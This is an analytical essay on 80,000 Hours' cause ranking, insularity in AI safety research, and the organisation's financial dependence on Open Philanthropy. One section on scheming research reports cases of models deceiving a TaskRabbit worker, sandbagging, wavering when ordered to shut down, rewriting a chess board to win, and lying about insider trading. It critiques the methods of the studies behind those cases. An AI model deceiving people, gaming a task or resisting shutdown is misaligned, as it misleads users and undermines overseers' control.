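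They are much less suitable judges of whether any of these dangers matters more than factory farming. As 80,000 Hours explains in *Research process and principles*, people usually become experts in a subject because they think it important, so as a group they are likely to overrate it. 80,000 Hours says it tries to correct for this by using its own judgement and talking to accomplished generalists outside the field. But it also says that most of its outside advisers share its basic worldview, and that it would probably struggle to find out if this worldview were deeply mistaken.

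Arden Koehler, who ran the website, explained in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* how she made the ranking before the 2025 revision. She surveyed staff and outside advisers, didn't publish the results, and made the final decision herself, starting from the previous list. She said that 80,000 Hours would like advisers who have both expertise and shared values, but that people with similar values tend to be more eager to help. A commenter noted that all six advisers then named on the site had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Koehler answered that there were too many others to list.

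This could create a circle in which 80,000 Hours persuades people that AI is the top problem, some of them become researchers, and their opinions then help it decide what the top problem is. But the circle doesn't explain everything on the list. 80,000 Hours says that only a handful of people work on AI-enabled power grabs, so that problem can't rank highly because many former advisees are promoting their own speciality.

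### Counting the same opinion several times

Agreement is weaker evidence when people have copied one another, and a little arithmetic shows how much weaker.

Suppose ten researchers answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and we start with no idea which answer is right. Eight say yes and two say no. If they judged independently, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. The two noes cancel two of the yeses, which leaves odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, so the probability that the answer is yes is 92%.

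Suppose instead that seven of the eight who said yes had simply adopted one career adviser's opinion, and that the adviser also has a 60% chance of being right. Their seven answers then count as one judgement, which leaves two independent yeses and two independent noes, and the probability is back to 50%. If the adviser surveyed these ten people and became more confident, it would be counting its own opinion seven times.

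Real researchers usually fall somewhere between exact copies of one another and full independence. If n people make equally reliable estimates of a quantity, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates.

| People asked | Worth, if r = 0 | Worth, if r = 0.1 | Worth, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
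| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, asking a thousand of them is little more informative than asking three whose errors are independent, and asking even more hardly helps. Adding ten equally competent people who came to the question by separate routes would help far more.

Nobody knows how correlated the judgments of researchers in the catastrophic-risk community are, and a shared source doesn't always make the correlation high. If ten mathematicians check the same proof and agree that it's correct, their agreement is strong evidence, because each had a chance to find a mistake. If researchers read an 80,000 Hours article, examined the argument and found it sound, their agreement is some evidence too. But a claim about how dangerous AI will be in ten years is harder to check than a proof, and people who entered the field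 because the argument convinced them aren't a random sample of those who heard it.

80,000 Hours could learn more from its surveys by asking people how they first came to think a problem was important, and by separately reporting the answers of those who reached that view without its help. If their answers matched everyone else's, the charge of circularity would be much weaker.

### Why beginners defer anyway

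Some deference is unavoidable, because a 21-year-old choosing a degree can't personally assess the arguments about AI, engineered pandemics and animal welfare. Someone who won't listen to 80,000 Hours will usually listen to parents, friends or a bank's recruiters, who have spent less time on how to do good. The website may well be the best of these guides.

In a call before 2019, 80,000 Hours gave someone advice that was too relaxed about the risks of certain biological research. The person later published work that they came to regret, because they feared it might help lay the groundwork for dangerous technologies.

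80,000 Hours tells readers not to follow it blindly. It says it is "pretty sure" the order of its list is wrong in at least some ways, and explains which assumptions matter most. Factory farming and global health, for example, would rank higher without its views on AI, existential risk and future generations. It offers readers a process for making their own list and links to rival lists, including the United Nations' list of global issues. Staff disagree with one another, and Todd wondered in the 2020 podcast whether longtermism was mistaken.

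Some of its other choices work against this advice, though. Its advisers give priority to people interested in reducing AI risk, so an ambitious student can guess that naming AI risk will help their application. And because 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, a reader who accepts its invitation to compare AI with factory farming will find that only the case for working on AI is kept up to date.

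One commenter on the 2025 decision thought that the old 80,000 Hours could help people who weren't ready to commit to a single worldview, and smaller advisers couldn't quickly fill the gap. A staff member replied that the older material would stay online, and publishing the decision would let other organisations adjust their plans. More advisers of comparable size would make deference safer, since beginners would at least defer to different people.

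Defenders also say that effective altruists defer less than most groups. One forum member thought that academics defer significantly more and rarely ask whether their own field is worth having, while effective altruists often ask whether parts of their movement do more harm than good. Another, with nine years in physics and materials science, disagreed, saying that scientists have to cite evidence and usually defer to real experts, whereas effective altruists sometimes defer to bloggers with no expertise. Both relied on their own experience rather than data. Academia has orthodoxies too, but a physicist can test predictions in a laboratory much sooner than anyone can check a forecast about the next few decades.

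Deference to 80,000 Hours does less damage when people are open about it. If a student says "I work on AI because 80,000 Hours thinks it matters most, and I trust them", nobody will mistake that for an independent judgment. But ten years later, when that student is a researcher answering a survey about which problems matter most, they may have forgotten that they never checked, and their answer could be taken as their own conclusion.

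## AI safety research and training as a closed circle

80,000 Hours now ranks the world's problems partly by asking researchers who study global catastrophes, so it matters how broad that group is. In late 2025, *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argued that the group is small and closed. It said that people who worry about existential risk from AI have built a community in which a newcomer can train, win a grant and publish without ever leaving it.

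Many AI safety researchers work in London or around San Francisco, where colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has hired people from the companies that build those models, from Coefficient Giving and from 80,000 Hours. It grew out of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

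US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to private donors, who very often have strong ties to effective altruism. A small group of such donors also funds programmes that train newcomers, such as ARENA and MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. That gives Transformer a reason to soften its criticism of the funder, and it said that people generally seem to handle these overlaps in good faith. But it also published a long criticism of its funder's circle, which is some evidence that grantees can do so.

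Researchers publish much AI safety work without peer review, in which independent experts check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. They often post it instead on LessWrong, an online forum, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot where newcomers must win the trust of existing members. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in his area is "like three years in the rest of the world".

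In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write papers for those places, and that they were too busy.

Some of this is normal in machine learning, where researchers of every kind post papers online before review and some overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to write their reviews. The remark about already working with everyone is more worrying, because people who think that won't look for outsiders who have spotted their mistakes.

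### Mechanistic interpretability

One of Transformer's two main examples is the recent enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer AI models by finding out what their internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, thinks the field has put far too much into it. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that more than a decade of effort had produced almost nothing of lasting use.

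They compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A large model takes up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also listed methods that had disappointed, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a model supposedly relied on. A 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random values.

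They wrote in AI Frontiers that attention should follow results and not mainly "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They gave no figures on grants and no example of a researcher who had switched topics for money. They suggested another explanation for the enthusiasm, that mathematically minded people find a tidy mechanical account appealing. Hendrycks also has a rival approach to promote, called representation engineering, which studies patterns across many artificial neurons at once.

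In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to the field ignore mainstream academic conferences and so keep spending time rediscovering existing methods.

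Defenders of interpretability research have reasons that don't depend on who pays them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2025 essay that looking inside models could help explain their scientific predictions, for instance about proteins, and that without it people will struggle to judge whether AI systems are sentient. He hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a journal paper, lists unsolved problems in the field and has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several nonprofits.

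The example is weaker evidence of groupthink than it first appears. In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind cut back work on their leading method, sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activity into a few meaningful components. The method had done worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks is also a prominent member of the field he was criticising. The grants may have been badly chosen, but people in the field noticed the poor results and argued about them in public.

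### Scheming and the chimpanzees

Transformer's other example is research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its makers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Those attempts to teach apes language began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". But the researchers were raising the apes almost as their own children and mostly wrote down the impressive moments. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, imagined taking his own chimpanzee, Nim, to Africa as an interpreter. Then he recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence"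 was 16 signs begging for an orange, and funders soon withdrew.

Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in the scheming studies: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and control conditions, vague theory, and exaggerated conclusions. In a famous story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to block bots. People who repeat the story rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so it may just have been following instructions.

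Menacing scenarios can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to finish a task at all costs and then ordered to shut down may waver between the two instructions. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.

They connected these faults to the people doing the work. They wrote that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. They didn't count these authors, which is a small weakness in a paper about anecdotal evidence. As far as they could see, none of the main studies had yet passed formal peer review.

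The critics wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously. They accepted some of the findings, including that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong opponent.

Researchers who run such tests can reasonably reply that they don't need controls to show that a model doesn't always obey its rules, because one clear violation is enough. Researchers who saw a model lie about insider trading in an experiment called the result an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen in practice. But claims about why a model broke its rules, or how likely it is to do so again, still need a comparison.

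The critique's twelve authors all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body in the same field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists the institute with Apollo Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams as places whose staff could go on to found organisations that bring more people into AI safety. So the field can produce fundamental criticism of itself, and it may help that these critics draw government salaries. The correction of the ape studies also came from an insider, Terrace, who had been one of the enthusiasts.

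### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured part of how closed AI safety research is by comparing it with AI ethics research. They associate AI safety with control of powerful systems and existential risk, while AI ethics concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checking the results with a language model. They classed a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

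In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors worked in the same field, either AI safety or AI ethics. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. These percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 collaborations being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If people had picked co-authors without regard to field, about 49 would have been between the two, rather than 17.

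Roytburg and Miller also emphasised that very few people connect safety and ethics research. They found that most of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. They then repeated the calculation on two artificial networks. In one, they kept the collaborations but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but chose the co-authors at random.

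| Safety–ethics chains that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Random co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Most of the concentration remains when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. A few people have a great many co-authors, so chains between any two groups would tend to run through them. The division between safety and ethics adds only about five points for the top 1% and two for the top 5%. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, which is also a modest difference.

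The mix of keywords suggests a less closed field. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had used both safety and ethics keywords, 27% only safety keywords and 22% only ethics keywords. The 83.1% seems to come from a calculation that either excludes the authors who used both or assigns each of them to one side. Excluding them would remove the people most likely to work across the two groups.

The study doesn't show which group is responsible for the gap, because it would look the same whichever one avoided the other. Both have reasons to do so. Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller also didn't compare this gap with the one between, say, computer vision and language processing, where most people presumably also write with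 others in their own field.

Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of influence, since people may read and cite authors they would never write with. Roytburg and Miller did not use citations because they thought them a noisy signal. They also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of Transformer's circle publishes, so that circle may be tighter than the conference papers suggest.

Research on AI bias is concentrated too. *Whose fairness?* (2026) covers 692 papers, 389 from the United States and 70 from Britain, the next largest producer. Its citation counts suggest that work on general fairness relies heavily on the field's own founding papers. Critics of AI safety often come from this neighbouring field, which shows some of the same patterns even though it has no career adviser like 80,000 Hours that could account for them.

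### How many topics

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found far more variety than the public argument about extinction would suggest. They grouped the papers by eight kinds of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, where errors or unusual cases in the data make a system perform badly. Others included deliberate attacks on a model and a lack of monitoring. Much of this work resembles the safety engineering that other industries have done for decades.

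The variety comes partly from the search, which looked for AI papers containing words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". It would include a paper on helping a classifier cope with blurry photographs, written by an engineer who has never heard of effective altruism. The search also stopped in November 2023 and excluded LessWrong. The results therefore show that many people work on making AI safe, but not that the people 80,000 Hours sends into the field work on many different things.

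People in the field don't always use the broad meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this doesn't fit well with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. So a student can read that the field welcomes anyone who wants to reduce harm, and then find that its jobs and fellowships mostly concern a smaller set of dangers.

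Concern about those dangers has nevertheless spread well beyond the circle. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the circle's term for the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival.

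### Who gets trained

Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. But the people it admits have varied qualifications. In a MATS survey of former fellows, 40% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. By contrast, experts told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that technical safety research was work for top PhD candidates.

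Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that fellows vary widely in age and formal credentials, but that in practice an applicant needs some research to show. This requirement is close to a test of ability and should be fairer than judging people by their university, but it still favours those who had the time, equipment and contacts to do research before applying.

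The same survey shows how MATS draws people into a shared network, though its degree figures don't measure what fellows believe before or after the programme. Among fellows, 63% had met a research collaborator at MATS, and 78% said that their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post. By 2026 MATS had 527 alumni, and 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security.

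### The outside critics

Some outsiders think career advice helps hold AI safety research and training together. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in the journal First Monday, treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community has four sources of strength, which support one another. These are online community-building (web forums and career advising), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus group, read the forums, choose a career to reduce AI risk, and later build language models at a company while reading safety papers on the same forums.

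Many people's lives have roughly followed this pattern, and the account explains better than most how advice and research could reinforce each other. But it covers only one community, deliberately leaving out AI ethics and other groups, so it can't show that AI safety is more self-contained than they are. Similar patterns exist in other fields, such as medicine, where students also join societies, follow mentors and read the journals those mentors recommend.

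In a 2022 WIRED article that names 80,000 Hours, Gebru blamed effective altruism for a race to build harmful AI systems. This seems partly right, because some company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then argue that they must build it before somebody worse does, which Transformer calls safety-washing. But companies with no interest in effective altruism also want to build the most capable models, and they probably would have raced without it.

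Gebru and the writer Émile Torres later went further, tracing the wish to build AGI back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement and grouping effective altruism with six other schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists acting on their more extreme thought experiments. In any case, an idea's origins are a poor guide to whether the people who hold it today listen to criticism, which is what matters here.

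It has also become harder to say who belongs to the circle these critics describe. Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, which have no shortage of students for it. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 pure safety papers at the big conferences, written by thousands of people. Many of these researchers can't have come through effective altruism, since 80,000 Hours counts only a few thousand people working on the gravest risks. The British and US governments have also set up institutes, and Christiano became head of safety at the US one. His appointment shows that a new institution can still hire from the old circle.

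### What made the field narrow

AI safety research was a narrow field before effective-altruist career advisers promoted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where modern alignment research began, about a decade before 80,000 Hours existed, and 80,000 Hours didn't rank AI first until 2016. Krueger said that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. When only a few people take a question seriously, they will naturally befriend, hire and cite one another, so the academics who dismissed AI safety share some responsibility for its closed circle.

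Geography and access to models have the same effect, with or without career advisers. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and companies keep the best models closed. Many researchers therefore feel that they have to work in industry, which usually means moving to one of a few cities. Some company employees say they have little more access than academics do, but people still move because they believe otherwise. Companies also restrict what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that this discouraged people from starting certain projects.

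Funding affects research topics more directly. Staff at MATS have acknowledged that their funders' preferences partly shape which mentors they offer. They largely agree with those preferences, but have looked for other donors so that they can support more speculative research. A funder's priorities can also leave gaps. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable, and says it was glad that a separate fund had been paying for some in the meantime. But Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates its support for the field to 2015, when there was little to support. Without that money, the field might have been smaller but no more varied.

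Much less evidence links this narrowness to career advice. Coefficient Giving's surveys asked people what had brought them into the field, but not whether they then thought or wrote differently from colleagues who came another way. Advisers may even widen a field by sending in people who would otherwise never have heard of it. I know of no study that compares advised and unadvised researchers at the same organisation by the topics they choose, the people they write with or the sources they cite.

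*AI safety undervalues founders*, a post on the movement's forum, makes the most specific complaint. According to the post, 80,000 Hours gives more attention to researchers and academics than to people who start organisations, and the founders who do appear on its podcast almost always have research-heavy roles. In the post's account, this preference comes from the movement's own founders, who were largely academics and technical employees and admired original research more than building companies or managing people. In 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or bring others into the field.

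## Open Philanthropy's grants to 80,000 Hours, 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, publicly listed thirteen awards to 80,000 Hours between 2017 and early 2025, totaling about $39.4 million. These awards make up most of what it has paid the organization.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | General | $1,125,000 |
| February 2018 | General | $510,000 |
| February 2019 | General, over two years | $4,795,803 |
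| February 2020 | General | $3,457,284 |
| 2022 | Marketing | $3,000,000 |
| May 2022 | General | $1,250,000 |
| January 2023 | General | $1,200,000 |
| April 2023 | Marketing | $2,492,000 |
| May 2023 | General | $5,575,238 |
| October 2023 | General (two grants) | $4,250,000 |
| October 2023 | Marketing | $2,400,000 |
| October 2024 | General | $6,600,000 |
| February 2025 | Marketing | $2,700,000 |

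The total is approximate. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists the February 2020 grant as $2,893,125, about $564,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure, and neither source explains the difference. The total may also be missing a grant. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* (2025) describes the latest marketing grant as following support from December 2023. Open Philanthropy lists no grant for that month, though the date may just be another one for one of the October grants.

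The February 2025 grant was still the last on the list when Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November. 80,000 Hours now includes 2026 among the years in which it received money from the funder, so Coefficient Giving has given again since. 80,000 Hours publishes the years in which each donor gave, but only a range for the total.

The list has no entry for 2021, when 80,000 Hours took in $1.2 million, spent $3.4 million and drew on its reserves. At the end of 2020, it thought it had raised enough to last until the end of 2022 with a year's spending left over. But it underestimated its office costs and expected salaries to rise by 7% when they rose by 15%, so it set out to raise another $1.25 million in mid-2022. Open Philanthropy gave it that amount in May.

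### How dependent is 80,000 Hours?

The answer ranges from 44% to about 90%, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Funder's share |
|---|---|
| All donations to January 2026, from the donor list alone | At least 44% |
| All donations to January 2026, from the thirteen awards | About 69% |
| Income from 2017 to 2024 | About 70% |
| General budget, October 2023 to June 2024 | 80% |
| General and marketing budgets, October 2023 to June 2024 | About 85% |
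| Budget for 2025 | About 89% |

The lowest figure, 44%, comes from the donor list of 80,000 Hours, which puts Coefficient Giving in a bracket of "over £20 million" out of about £45 million received. The bracket has no upper limit, so 44% is a minimum, and the rest of the list allows a higher one. If every other donor with its own entry had given the most its bracket allows, they would have given about £10.6 million in total. The list also mentions "several" anonymous donors in each of the four lowest brackets. Five in each, all giving the maximum, would add about £7.8 million. That would still leave Coefficient Giving with about 59%, ignoring gifts too small to be listed.

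The awards themselves give a better estimate. Open Philanthropy converted its May 2023 grant at about $1.26 to the pound. At that rate, the thirteen awards come to about £31 million, or 69% of the total.

Open Philanthropy's share of 80,000 Hours' funding has risen, so averages over the organization's whole life understate the recent share. In December 2023, 80,000 Hours asked the public for $1.2 million to cover the last 20% of its general budget for nine months, because Open Philanthropy had already funded the other 80%. Open Philanthropy was also funding the marketing budget, which was separate. If monthly marketing spending matched the 2024 average, Open Philanthropy was funding about 85% of the total budget.

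80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts* list a 2025 budget of $10.43 million. The October 2024 and February 2025 grants total $9.3 million, which would be 89% of that budget if both were meant for 2025. This is a guess, because neither grant had a published end date.

From 2017 to 2024, Open Philanthropy awarded 80,000 Hours $36.7 million, almost as much as the $36.9 million that 80,000 Hours spent. Single-year comparisons are misleading because the grants were awarded unevenly from year to year. Grants dated 2024 equal 64% of the $10.38 million that 80,000 Hours spent that year, those dated 2023 equal 176% of that year's spending, and no grants are dated 2021.

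80,000 Hours could not keep its present size without Open Philanthropy's funding. Its income from everyone else averaged at most about $2 million a year over that period, roughly enough to cover the $2.4 million it spent in 2019. It had 12 staff that year, compared with 31 in 2024.

80,000 Hours would have time to adjust, though. Its income exceeded its spending by about $15.6 million over the eight years, which would cover around 18 months at the 2024 rate, but it had already committed some of that money to future budgets. It aims to keep a year of basic running costs in reserve because it can't quickly change what it earns or spends.

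### The rule that made 80,000 Hours find other donors

Open Philanthropy started out with a limit on its share. When it made its first grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) explained how it would work out the next one at the start of 2018. 80,000 Hours could expect the smallest of three sums:

- $1.25 million;
- the amount it raised from other donors in 2017;
- the amount it needed to bring its bank balance up to $3.75 million.

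While the limit based on other donors applied, Open Philanthropy matched every dollar that 80,000 Hours raised elsewhere. The bank balance limit stopped 80,000 Hours from hoarding cash. If it had raised $1 million from others but already had $3 million in the bank, the grant would have been $750,000.

Open Philanthropy expected to give between $750,000 and $1.25 million. It gave $510,000 because, it explained, the matching limit turned out to be the smallest of the limits on the grant. Other donors had given about $1 million in the year to February 2017, so their support seems to have halved once a large funder arrived, perhaps because they thought 80,000 Hours no longer needed them. But 80,000 Hours' accounts show $2.03 million of income in 2017, which leaves about $900,000 after Open Philanthropy's grant, so the size of the drop depends on which donations Open Philanthropy counted.

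The matching rule seems to have lasted one year. The February 2019 grant was more than nine times as large as the one before. In 2020, Open Philanthropy set the size of its grant by combining the judgements of a committee on support for effective altruism, and its brief descriptions of later grants mention no limit tied to other donors. When 80,000 Hours left 20% for the public in 2023, it presented this as its own wish for a variety of donors rather than a limit set by Open Philanthropy, and it left no such gap in the marketing budget.

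A matching rule makes an organisation's size depend on its fundraising and takes staff away from advising, which are decent reasons to drop it. If Open Philanthropy thinks another million dollars would do more good at 80,000 Hours than anywhere else, it is odd to withhold the money because other donors gave less. But the rule also let those donors slow the organisation's growth if they thought its advice wasn't worth funding. Since the rule was dropped, a single funder has been able to pay for that growth even if they disagree.

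### Why GiveWell has a cap

Coefficient Giving does limit its support for another adviser, GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. GiveWell says that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have capped their support at 20% of its operating expenses. The cap does not apply to money for the charities themselves, and Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million in 2026 for grants that GiveWell recommends.

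GiveWell and Coefficient Giving have close ties despite the cap. Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient Giving's. Still, GiveWell could keep most of its staff if it lost Coefficient Giving's operating support.

A cap on Open Philanthropy's funding at 20% of 80,000 Hours' 2024 costs would have been about $2.1 million. The actual limit would have been much lower, because costs would also have fallen without the rest of Open Philanthropy's money. If all other donors gave $2 million a year and had to cover 80% of the budget, the budget could be no more than $2.5 million, about a quarter of what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024.

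So the choice was between a small adviser with several donors and a large one with a dominant donor. Someone who thinks the advice is excellent will prefer the large one. But GiveWell's readers risk some of their money on its recommendations, while readers of 80,000 Hours may stake years of their working lives, so a public limit on one donor's share seems at least as justified for career advice as for GiveWell. Coefficient Giving could have phased in a limit, say by promising in 2019 that its share would fall by five percentage points a year, which would have given 80,000 Hours time to find other donors.

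### Trustees who worked for the funder

Until the end of March 2025, 80,000 Hours was a project of Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity with an American sister organisation. The foundation's trustees were legally responsible for 80,000 Hours but left daily decisions to its director. Two of the trustees also worked for Open Philanthropy, the main donor.

Eli Rose became a trustee of the charity in February 2024, and Claire Zabel resigned as one in March 2024. They had run Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey together. According to the charity's audited accounts, which the register publishes under the title *Effective Ventures Foundation*, their jobs at Open Philanthropy gave them "significant influence" over some of its funding decisions about several of the charity's projects. The accounts don't name the projects.

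From late March 2024 the board had only three members, including Rose. They were legally responsible for 80,000 Hours when Open Philanthropy awarded it $6.6 million in October 2024 and $2.7 million in February 2025. The board usually postponed a decision if any trustee opposed it.

A third link is Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2017 grant for Open Philanthropy, was one of two investigators of the 2018 grant, and served as a trustee of the charity until August 2023. The accounts don't give the date Beckstead joined the board, so they don't establish that the two roles overlapped.

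The charity kept a register of conflicts of interest, asked trustees to declare any at the start of each meeting and before written resolutions, and made new trustees sign a declaration. According to the accounts, another trustee, Patrick Gruban, took no part in decisions on grants to Effective Altruism Germany, which he used to co-direct. The accounts contain no such statement about Rose or Zabel, though the two may well have left the room when their employer's grants came up, or kept out of the matter at Open Philanthropy.

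It isn't unusual for a big donor to have someone on a charity's board, which may help the donor spot trouble sooner. But trustees must act in the charity's interest, which sometimes means depending less on the donor. A trustee employed by that donor would be poorly placed to press for this.

The charity listed the loss of major donors among its main risks. It said it depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding, worked "very closely" with several of the funder's grant-makers, and expected ample warning if support ended. In the year to June 2025, Open Philanthropy supplied £7.1 million of the charity's £11.2 million in donations and grants, or 63%. The share was 47% the year before, but about £8.4 million of that year's income passed through Giving What We Can, one of the charity's projects, to other charities. Excluding that money, the share was about 65%.

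The charity had already lost one major donor in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed. It paid £3.3 million to settle claims by the exchange's bankruptcy estate, looked for new donors and cut back the projects affected. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry and found that the trustees had protected the charity's funds properly. The inquiry was about FTX, so its findings don't apply to Open Philanthropy's place on the board.

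### The separation of April 2025

80,000 Hours had considered a split at various times since about 2020, and in May 2023 it investigated whether the time was right. It said it had outgrown the arrangement and wanted a governing structure suited to its own work. In November 2023 the trustees, including Zabel, decided to turn all the charity's projects into independent organisations. This meant giving up control of everything they ran, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the funder wanted its employees on the board to control 80,000 Hours.

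On 1 April 2025, 80,000 Hours became two British organisations with separate boards. 80,000 Hours Foundation is a charity, and 80,000 Hours Limited is a non-profit company but not a registered charity. A staff member explained under the forum summary of the 80,000 Hours review that the British regulator doesn't regard all career advice as clearly charitable, for example when the person is considering a job at a for-profit company. Donors pay more tax when they give to an organisation that isn't a charity, so the foundation can collect donations and pay for the clearly charitable work, while the company does the rest.

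The new boards are responsible only for 80,000 Hours, whereas the old trustees also had to consider the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, many with the same main donor. This is an improvement, but it does little to reduce the dependence on one funder, because a board that disagreed with Coefficient Giving would still have to find about $9 million a year elsewhere. Board members who have never worked for the funder may also not be independent of it, since in such a small field they may run an organisation that it supports.

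### Did the money choose the causes?

Critics worry that dependence on Open Philanthropy's money determines which problems 80,000 Hours recommends. Its staff replied to one critic in December 2023 that they had been interested in longtermist causes for several years before Open Philanthropy's first grant. 80,000 Hours already ranked AI first when that grant arrived, which supports their account.

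The critic noted that Open Philanthropy was providing 80% of 80,000 Hours' budget and that both organisations had become more longtermist. They asked why anyone else should donate if the funder would "prop up" 80,000 Hours for as long as it served the funder's aims. The staff replied that people who didn't find its causes pressing could reasonably give elsewhere, and that they welcomed competition. This was an honest answer, but if sceptical donors give elsewhere, the remaining donors will be those who agree with the organisation.

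In 2017 the funder described its grant to 80,000 Hours as support for groups that were expanding the effective altruism community. It now lists every grant to 80,000 Hours, including that one, under capacity building for global catastrophic risks. This might affect the organisation's later choices, because if its staff decided that global health mattered more than AI, their work would no longer fit the programme that pays most of their salaries.

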